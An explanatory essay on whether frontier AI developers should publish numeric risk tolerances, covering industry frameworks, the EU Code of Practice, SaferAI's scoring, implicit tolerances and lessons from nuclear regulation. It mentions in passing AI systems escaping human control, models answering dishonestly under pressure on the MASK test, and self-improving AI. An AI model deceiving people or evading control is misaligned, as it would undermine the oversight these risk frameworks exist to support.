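# Whether frontier AI should have explicit numeric risk tolerances

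## What is a numeric risk tolerance, and does frontier AI have any?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI develop such models and publish policies on the worst harms their models might contribute to, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that acts outside human control. Any such policy raises the question of how likely a disaster of that kind may be before a company has to stop or add safeguards.

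A numeric risk tolerance is a stated maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such figures for decades. Frontier AI developers have mostly avoided them, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether the developers are right to do so.

### Risks, estimates and limits

In this field, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk estimate is a judgement or calculation of how large a risk is, expressed as a figure ("1 in 10,000 a year") or a word ("low"). A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Unlike an estimate, which is a claim about the world and may be wrong, a criterion is a choice that people can defend or attack but cannot measure. A numeric tolerance is a risk acceptance criterion stated as a maximum probability, and people can apply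 it only by comparing it with a risk estimate.

Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. For example, a company might promise to tighten its security once a model can guide a person with basic science training through making a known pathogen. This promise specifies when the company must act, but sets no maximum acceptable probability of an attack after it has acted.

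According to a note in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which came out of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit in Paris, there are no universally accepted definitions for the various kinds of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines "risk thresholds" in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as explicit limits on the estimated risk from deploying a model. These limits typically combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as deaths or economic damage, which makes them numeric risk tolerances.

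A numeric risk tolerance has to specify a harm, its severity, a maximum probability and a period. Suppose a developer announced that the probability of its models giving essential help to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. Without the period, readers couldn't tell whether the limit applied to a week or a century.

Coverage is easier to leave vague, since "its models" might mean each model or all of them together. Small probabilities of separate events roughly add up, so if the limit applies to each model and the company runs ten, the company could run a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Five companies of that size would bring the total to 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 1 in 200 over a decade, even if every model stayed within its limit. If the 1 in 100,000 were instead a limit for the whole industry, those fifty models would have to average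 1 in 5 million each.

A numeric risk tolerance also has to state both probability and severity. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, which is useful but loses information. A 1-in-100 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths both have an expected harm of 0.1 deaths, but few people would treat them as interchangeable.

A numeric tolerance also depends on what the developer counts as its own contribution to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level after them. It also describes a growing reliance on marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. Developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.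 A company that compares itself only with its rivals can report a small addition each time while the total keeps rising. The invented tolerance also relies on a baseline, because whether a model's help was "essential" depends on what the attacker could have got from a textbook, a search engine or another company's model.

### Two tolerances in working use

Ziosi and colleagues report that, under the US federal aviation regulator's 1988 guidance, the probability of failure conditions that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The description of the failure covers both the harm and its severity, and the unit of exposure is an hour of flight. If a type of aircraft flies ten million hours a year, a failure at exactly that rate would occur about once in a hundred years.

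The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two limits for the public's risk of death per plant-year. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, which differ by a factor of 100, the operator has to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. So even an industry with explicit numbers leaves a good deal to judgement within that range.

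### What developers have promised

Frontier AI companies came closest to a joint promise on tolerable risk in May 2024, when 16 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether their models had breached them. In the most extreme circumstances, according to the UK government's press release, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, before the Paris summit in early 2025. More companies joined later.

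The signatories did not promise to attach a probability to the word "intolerable", though a reader might expect one because the word comes from the theory of risk tolerance. A company could honour the commitment with a capability threshold, and most signatories wrote one.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, judging it against criteria set in advance, and proceeding with a model only if the risks are acceptable.

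The final text nevertheless requires no numeric limit. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present level. They "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates into the tiers. They must estimate probability, but they can do so in words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a grid entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as a version with percentages and sums in euros. Signatories must also add a safety margin for uncertainties, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, but they need not express the margin as a number.

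Providers still have a duty to choose an acceptable level of risk in advance and give reasons for it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set this level themselves, but that pre-defined criteria prevent them from shifting it just before a release. This constraint is stronger when outsiders can tell whether a provider has met the criterion, but the Code applies "measurable" to the tiers, which concern capabilities, and not to the chance of harm.

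### What the frameworks contain

A December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

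Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance.

Those low marks come mostly from missing probabilities and procedures. Eight of the twelve companies scored at least 25% for describing in words the risk they would not accept. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent in each risk area. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

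These statements specify severity, but a tolerance also needs a probability. Stelling and colleagues found that no company expressed its tolerance as probability times severity. The highest score on that criterion was 10%, which Meta received for expressing a hope that researchers would get better at quantifying risks and benefits, and OpenAI and the start-up Magic for partly numeric definitions of severe harm. They also found that no company documented a process for arriving at a tolerance. Google DeepMind stated that it had set no explicit acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), because those thresholds were still exploratory.

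The percentages depend on an ideal that SaferAI itself promotes, in which a risk tolerance consists of a probability and a severity. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, with its framework. Someone who thinks numeric tolerances are a mistake could fairly regard a low score as no criticism. The researchers read only the published frameworks, so a company might have a figure it uses internally. But the central finding hardly depends on the scoring, since readers can check whether a framework states a probability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) similarly observes that Anthropic described the safeguards for its more dangerous models in words, without numerical thresholds or measurable performance criteria.

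Some of the scores are already out of date because developers have changed their frameworks. Anthropic's scores, for example, are based on the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with one that, among other changes, no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally. But when Ziosi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026, developers still most often expressed their acceptance criteria as capability thresholds, using ability as a stand-in for risk.

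Capability thresholds are an imperfect stand-in for risk because capability is only one cause of harm, and the others can change while the model stays the same. If the number of people trying to build a biological weapon doubles, or the equipment becomes cheap, the risk from an existing model rises even though it has crossed no new threshold. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers who rely on capability thresholds often neglect such outside factors, and that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when nobody ties them to a concrete accident or attack. They also consider the approach a poor fit for harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as damage to fundamental rights. They point to recent proposals that would keep capability thresholds but support them with quantitative risk tiers and models of particular scenarios.

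### Numbers that are not tolerances

Some frameworks do contain figures. For instance, OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This figure describes a capability, and nobody could work out from it how probable any harm is.

xAI's figures are easier to mistake for a tolerance, because the company presents them as risk acceptance criteria. In its framework of August 2025, xAI set two conditions for deploying a system. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like chemical or biological weapons. On MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise represents as true, it must give dishonest answers less than 1 time in 2.

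Both limits apply to scores on a test. Estimating the probability of harm from the answer rate would also require knowing how many people with harmful intentions use the model, how often each of them tries, whether an answer gives them something they could not find elsewhere, and how many could then carry out an attack. Suppose a model answers 1 restricted query in 20 and each attempt is independent. A user who tries fourteen phrasings of a request then has a better-than-even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, the 1 in 20 rate is not a determined user's chance of getting an answer, and it is an even poorer estimate of the chance that someone dies.

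The honesty limit is even less directly connected to harm. xAI uses it to address loss of control, but the rate of dishonest answers on a test doesn't specify the severity of a harm or the period in which it might occur, and there is no agreed way to convert that rate into the probability that an AI system escapes human control. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI had defined no tolerance for that risk. For misuse, xAI gives a severity (the hundred deaths or $1 billion) and, separately, a rate, but no estimate connecting the two.

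The figures still have some value because an outsider with access to the model and the test could check them, unlike terms such as "meaningful uplift" or "acceptable risk". Stelling and colleagues report that no company specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate under 1% for attempts to get around them. xAI's answer rate comes closer to such a threshold than their wording suggests. But the answer rate is a performance standard for a safeguard, and a company could set many such standards without stating how much risk it accepts.

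### The dispute

People disagree about whether developers should state their risk tolerance in figures. Experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), favoured quantitative risk tiers, with systematic qualitative modelling where numbers are inadequate. The Frontier Model Forum grants that risk thresholds provide the most direct link between risk and its effects on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement" because reliable estimates are hard to produce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the concern that companies would underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay under the limit. Other objections are that publishing any number would count against the company in court, make some chance of human extinction look acceptable,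 or put a figure on a danger to which the people exposed never agreed.

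## Does a developer that states no number still accept one?

SaferAI, a non-profit, found no probability in any of the twelve companies' risk tolerances, but it argues that developers choose one anyway. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it writes that a company that defines a capability threshold is "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether or not the company realises it. An implicit tolerance is the level of risk that a decision accepts without anyone stating it.

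SaferAI gives the example of a conversation its staff say they have often encountered. It concerns ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic's policy ties to a certain level of dangerous capability. A critic says ASL-3 is too dangerous because one kind of attack that could kill more than a million people is quite likely even with the safeguards in place. A defender disagrees and puts the chance at about 5%. When the critic asks whether 5% is acceptable, the defender says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and the risk of inaction is at least as high.

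The two people started by disagreeing about safeguards and ended with a severity, a probability and a judgement that the combination is acceptable. They would only have to add a time period to turn that into a numeric tolerance. SaferAI concludes that many disputes about capability thresholds are disputes about acceptable risk, which tests of a model cannot settle. A test might show that a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, but not that a 5% chance of a million deaths is worth taking.

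### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A model with certain capabilities and certain safeguards carries some probability of causing a given disaster over a given period, whether or not anyone has estimated it.
2. A developer that could hold the model back but releases it accepts that probability.
3. A developer that pairs a capability threshold with safeguards decides in advance which combinations of ability and protection it will release. It therefore also decides how much risk it will accept.
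4. If the developer leaves that level of risk unstated, it has still made the choice, but outsiders cannot see it or argue with it.

In step 2, "accepts" can mean either exposing people to a risk or being willing to tolerate it. Suppose a developer believes the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 20. Releasing the model exposes people to a 1 in 20 risk, but the developer might have refused to release it had it known the true risk. We can judge what the developer was willing to tolerate only from its own estimate.

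Step 3 holds only while conditions outside the company stay the same. If outside changes make a fixed threshold riskier, the company exposes people to more risk without having decided to tolerate more.

### Confidence that nobody has stated

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. They reviewed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable or set out a plan for estimating it.

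The "unreasonable confidence" in Collman and colleagues' title comes from the way these frameworks work. A company lists dangerous capabilities, tests for them and adds safeguards when a model has them. This protects people only if the list includes the capability that matters, the tests detect it and the safeguards hold. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance of failure at each of these three points. If each had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be about 14%. Getting that below 1% would mean reducing each chance to below about 1 in 300. These are not probabilities of catastrophe, because not every failure leads to a disaster. But a company that treats a reassuring test result as conclusive is acting as if the chances of failure were very small, without having shown that they are.

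In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that an estimate putting the risk below some percentage would have been a valid reason to leave it out, but a lack of understanding is not. By leaving persuasion out, Anthropic accepted whatever risk it carried without knowing how large that risk was.

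OpenAI came closer to stating a residual risk. Its December 2023 framework allowed it to keep developing a model it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, though it could deploy only models rated "medium" or below. Collman and colleagues count this as stating an acceptable level of risk in words, and they think that level is far too high.

They also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's understanding, so few numbers a company might publish would satisfy them. Their finding about missing figures doesn't depend on that belief. Their explanation is more speculative. They suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because these would show that continuing development is reckless, but a company might also give none because it thinks any estimate would be worthless.

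### What a decision reveals

A simple model shows how much an outsider can infer from a release. Suppose a developer maximises expected value, which means that it weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average. Let success be worth B and let a catastrophe cost L, both measured against holding the model back, which counts as zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of a release is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive when B is greater than p(B + L), so the developer releases when

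p < B/(B + L).

The ratio on the right is the developer's break-even probability, or its tolerance for that decision. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good, the tolerance is 1 in 100, and if it is 999,999 times as bad, the tolerance is one in a million. SaferAI's defender, who accepts 5%, must think a million deaths are at most 19 times as bad as success is good. The defender also thinks inaction is dangerous and includes avoiding that danger in B, which makes this judgment less callous than it sounds.

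A single decision to release or refuse gives only one bound on a developer's tolerance. If a developer believes p is 5% and releases, its tolerance must be above 5%, but it could be 6% or 60%. If it refuses, its tolerance is 5% or less, and could be one in a billion. To narrow the range, an outsider would need to see both decisions with the same stakes, such as a release at 2% and a refusal at 4%. The bounds also hold for a developer that doesn't maximise expected value, as long as it has some cut-off above which it refuses.

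A company that has released a hundred models, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has shown very little about how much risk it would tolerate. A capability threshold is more informative because it separates the cases in which the company will go ahead from those in which it will not. SaferAI's claim is therefore stronger for thresholds than for single releases. But inferring a tolerance from a threshold still requires an estimate of the probability of disaster on each side of it.

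### Why there may be no single number

A developer may not have a definite probability in mind. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, notes that when people in AI laboratories speak of a 10% chance of doom, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 1% to 20%, what a release shows about the developer's tolerance depends on its decision rule. If the developer releases only when the release looks worthwhile at every probability in that range, its tolerance is above 20%. If it releases when the release looks worthwhile at one or more of those probabilities, it has shown only that its tolerance is above 1%. An outsider who doesn't know which rule the developer follows can infer only that the tolerance is above 1%, but under either rule the developer couldn't claim to be keeping to a limit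 of one in a million.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to a fixed probability for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He is right that there is no single probability of disaster from AI as such. But a developer deciding whether to release a particular model with particular safeguards has already made many of those choices, and it can ask how likely a disaster is given them.

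Inconsistent decisions are a bigger problem for the argument. A company might hold back one model over a 1% chance of a biological attack and release another with a 3% chance of an equally harmful cyberattack, for the same benefit. No single tolerance fits both decisions, since it would have to be at most 1% and also above 3%. Companies could easily make such decisions, because they set separate thresholds for separate dangers. A company that does has no implicit tolerance, only a series of accepted risks. But this inconsistency is a poor reason to leave the risks unstated. If the company had compared the two figures, it could have reversed both decisions and got the same benefit with a third of the risk.

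Under the formula, tolerance rises with the benefit. If L is 99 and B rises from 1 to 2, the break-even probability nearly doubles, from 1% to about 2%. A developer might therefore have a different tolerance for each model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei counts both the lost benefits and the prospect of authoritarian powers controlling AI as downsides of not building it. Anyone who shares that view will assign B a higher value and accept more risk.

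The break-even probability also depends on whose benefits and losses go into the formula. Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion, while a catastrophe would wipe out its value of $2 trillion. The company's break-even probability is about 1%. If the same release is worth $200 billion to society and a catastrophe would cost society $200 trillion, society's break-even probability is about 0.1%. The company would accept ten times as much risk as society should, because it cannot lose more than it has.

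A developer that doesn't release a model now can usually release it later. Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Take B as 1 and L as 99 again, and suppose that the risk today is 0.9%, just below the break-even level of 1%. The expected value of releasing now is about 0.1. If waiting a year reduced the benefit by a tenth but cut the risk to 0.3%, the expected value of waiting would be about 0.6. The developer should then wait, even though today's risk is within its tolerance. An outsider who concluded from the delay that the developer's tolerance was below 0.9% would be wrong. A refusal to release puts an upper bound on the developer's tolerance only if the alternative is to give up the model altogether.

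A developer that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway may count only the risk it adds. If the rivals alone create a probability q of catastrophe and the developer's participation raises it to p, taking part is worth (1 − p)B − (p − q)L. With the same stakes and a total risk of 10%, the developer goes ahead if it adds less than about 0.9 percentage points, whereas acting alone it would have stopped at a total risk of 1%. If it thinks its presence makes the industry safer, it may take part however large the total risk is.

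Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when it wrote that slowing down "could leave everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on q, which outsiders cannot observe and a company has an incentive to overestimate. When Collman and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's policy, they knew of no published analysis in which the company weighed the risk it caused against the risk it removed. Anthropic's own conduct may also affect q. If rivals are racing partly because Anthropic is, slowing down would remove some of the risk it treats as given.

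### The statements of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026).

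Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace, as Reuters noted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction was his own, so it does not establish that Anthropic tolerates that risk. If the company did tolerate a 10% chance, the simple model would imply that it thinks extinction is less than nine times as bad as success is good. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

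Hubinger's figure covered AI in general, including whatever Anthropic's competitors might build, and was not an estimate of the risk from the models Anthropic was selling. He called that risk low, citing the company's latest risk report, and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves (his full remarks are in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hindustan Times). The Opus release is therefore not evidence of whether Anthropic would release a model it believed had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

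If Anthropic's leaders share something like Hubinger's estimate, their conduct shows that they are willing to work at the frontier of an industry they think has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. They are therefore willing to take part in at least that much total risk, but their conduct doesn't establish a similar minimum for the risk they would add. To defend taking part, they need to believe that the danger would be about as great, or greater, without them.

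Coxon disputes that belief. He wrote that trying to align superintelligence at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that recent warning shots had made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to slow down. Amodei now also advocates coordination on pace, so he evidently doesn't regard his rivals' behaviour as fixed. The more feasible such an agreement is, the less of the 10% Anthropic can attribute to what others would do anyway.

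## What would published numbers make possible?

Outsiders who want to know how much risk a developer accepts have to infer it from staff remarks and from what the company releases. If the company published a limit, they could look it up. Advocates of numeric tolerances expect that published limits would also give outsiders something definite to dispute, make it harder for companies to move a limit after seeing a test result, and let people compare one danger or developer with another.

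Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early case for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the OECD note. They mainly argue that a capability threshold can target a capability that turns out to be harmless. A limit on risk concerns the likelihood and severity of harm to people outside the company, which is what society cares about.

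### Something definite to dispute

Suppose a developer announces that it will accept at most a 1% annual chance that criminals use its model to cause $500 million of damage. Anyone can then object that 1% is too high. To argue that the real risk is above 1%, they also need the developer's risk estimate and the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the developer assumes that 20 criminal groups are capable of an attack, that each makes two attempts a year, and that each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. The risk is then about 0.8% a year, which is within the limit. A police analyst who knows of 60 such groups would put it at about 2.4%. Both would know that they disagree only about the number of groups. If the developer had only called the risk "low", the analyst could have disagreed but wouldn't have known which assumption to dispute.

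Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this approach on nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage, both without and with AI. For one kind, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Researchers can use a result like that to decide where they need better data.

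In seven of the nine scenarios modelled, the AI of the time appeared to raise the risk. That count deserves little weight because most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

Some of that argument has already happened. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected to a question of the kind such studies ask experts, about an attacker's chance of completing one step with help from a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty. The commenter guessed that experts would do better if researchers just described the model and asked for the yearly risk. The commenter could object only because the researchers had disclosed their question.

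### From a tolerance to a test score

No laboratory test can measure the yearly probability of a cyberattack, so a developer needs to connect its tolerance to things it can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often people get around them.

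The developer sets scores and safeguards in pairs, so that a model that reaches a certain score must have safeguards of a certain strength. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the score and the security level determine the third. If the developer tightened its tolerance to 0.1%, it would have to strengthen its security or apply the same security at a lower score. If it could not reach the required security level, it would have to suspend development.

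Existing capability thresholds also pair abilities with safeguards. To justify each pairing, Campos and colleagues add a model of how the ability could lead to harm and an estimate of how much the safeguard helps. They admit making this link is still difficult. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would let a developer describe the harm in words and limit only its probability, as in "no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure". They think regulators should ultimately choose the tolerance through a democratic process, but want developers to state their own in the meantime.

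Developers have taken up little of this. SaferAI, where most of the framework's authors work, scored the twelve companies against it. Stelling and colleagues found that none had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind came closest, by explaining which threats its security levels were meant to counter. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was still urging Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The EU's Code of Practice takes up the idea only in part, since it leaves the numbers optional. The version published by the European Commission lists Anderljung among the code's vice-chairs.

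### Do poor numbers improve with use?

Murray and colleagues hope that experts will refine their estimates over time, and they cite nuclear power as an industry that moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of failures, estimates the probability of each and combines those probabilities. The first full-scale attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

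In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The Commission promoted nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team improved on earlier methods but had limited data. The press release for the final report nevertheless gave the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing a person living near a plant as one in five billion.

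After a congressman complained about the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by then regulated reactors, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The data were often inadequate, and the team couldn't quantify failures in which a single cause disables several components. The text was also so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow the reasoning. The group still called the approach the best available tool wherever there was enough data.

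In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. But Hendrie (1979), the Commission's chairman, sent Congress a statement that supported wider use of the method. The Commission told its staff that they could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

Two months later an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines numerical probabilities with engineering judgement. The Commission's historian writes that risk assessment was "dead" until the accident. This is hard to reconcile with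 the January statement, although a senior official recalled that the Commission's decision had a chilling effect on staff.

In this history, explicit probabilities let critics find specific faults, and the list of ways an accident could happen was valuable even when nobody could rely on the total. But the history doesn't establish that numbers improve with use. Three Mile Island didn't show that the total was right, since one accident can't confirm such a small probability. Experts still disagreed about the total after the Lewis review. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

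Publication alone was also not enough to produce the corrections. They came after a congressman wrote to the regulator with his doubts, independent experts reviewed the study, and the regulator accepted their findings. An earlier round of comments had achieved less because the study's staff ignored or evaded some valid criticisms.

AI developers would also need data to learn from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly figures show no such rise, researchers know they have to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Testing predictions this way could work for ordinary cybercrime, which happens all the time, but it would work badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, and worse if a new generation of AI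 models arrives before anyone has learned much about the last one.

### A limit fixed in advance

Suppose a company has spent a billion dollars on a model and then estimates that releasing it carries a 2% risk of disaster. The company has a strong incentive to decide that 2% is acceptable. If it had already published a limit of 1%, it would have to add safeguards, hold the model back, or announce that it was raising or ignoring the limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit guards against motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and makes the company more likely to act on its estimate at all. However, the limit would also give the company more reason to arrive at an estimate below 1%.

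When a company revises a risk limit, outsiders can see the change more easily if the limit is a number. Moving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 permits ten times as much risk, but it is much less clear how much more is permitted when "significant" uplift becomes "substantial" uplift. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggled to distinguish this from legitimate adaptation. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. A limit on total risk would not give a company that reason to lower its safeguards.

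A numeric limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues see this as an advantage for regulators, who would otherwise have to prescribe measures that might soon be out of date. But regulators would then have to check each company's estimates case by case, and perhaps make their own.

Publishing numbers changes a company's conduct only if somebody notices a breach and can impose consequences for it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Reputation plausibly affects both for AI developers, which compete for a small number of researchers. But this research is about public ratings in general, and a company might respond to a rating by improving little more than its documents.

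A company can also disclose a danger without committing to a limit. Anthropic's prospectus for investors devotes roughly 80 of its 261 main pages to risk factors, according to The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*. The prospectus warns of possible existential risks and describes a continuous series of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Investors who read it learn that the company considers its technology dangerous, but they could not use that warning to show that a particular release broke a promise.

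California has gone further with its law SB-53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A numeric limit would settle at least one case, where a company releases a model despite estimating that its risk exceeds the limit. This would help only if the company recorded the estimate before the release, let a regulator or auditor see it, and treated the limit as binding. Koessler and colleagues currently recommend that limits only inform decisions, in which case a company that exceeded its limit might owe the public an explanation but would not have broken a rule.

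### One unit for different dangers

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may spend its safety budget where it prevents less harm. Suppose $10 million of extra security would prevent an expected two deaths a year from cyberattacks, while the same sum spent on blocking dangerous biological requests would prevent 20. The company should start with biology, but it can know this only if it has estimated both risks in deaths. Koessler and colleagues concede that it could make this comparison without setting a limit on risk.

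Finding a common unit is harder than this example implies. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties, so anyone comparing the two has to decide how much money is equivalent to a life. If a developer describes a loss-of-control scenario only in words, there is no severity figure to convert.

Comparisons with other industries are also difficult because their standards differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A developer could find a precedent for almost any limit in that range. Regulators agree more closely on the risk to any one person, which many limit to 1 in a million a year.

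Even identical numbers can mean different things. Suppose two companies each promise to keep the chance of their AI causing a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10,000. Company A's limit covers all its models together over a year and counts all the risk they add compared with a world without AI. Company B's limit covers each of its five models separately over three months and counts only the risk a model adds to what competitors' products already make possible. In this example, that is a fifth of what the model would add in a world without AI.

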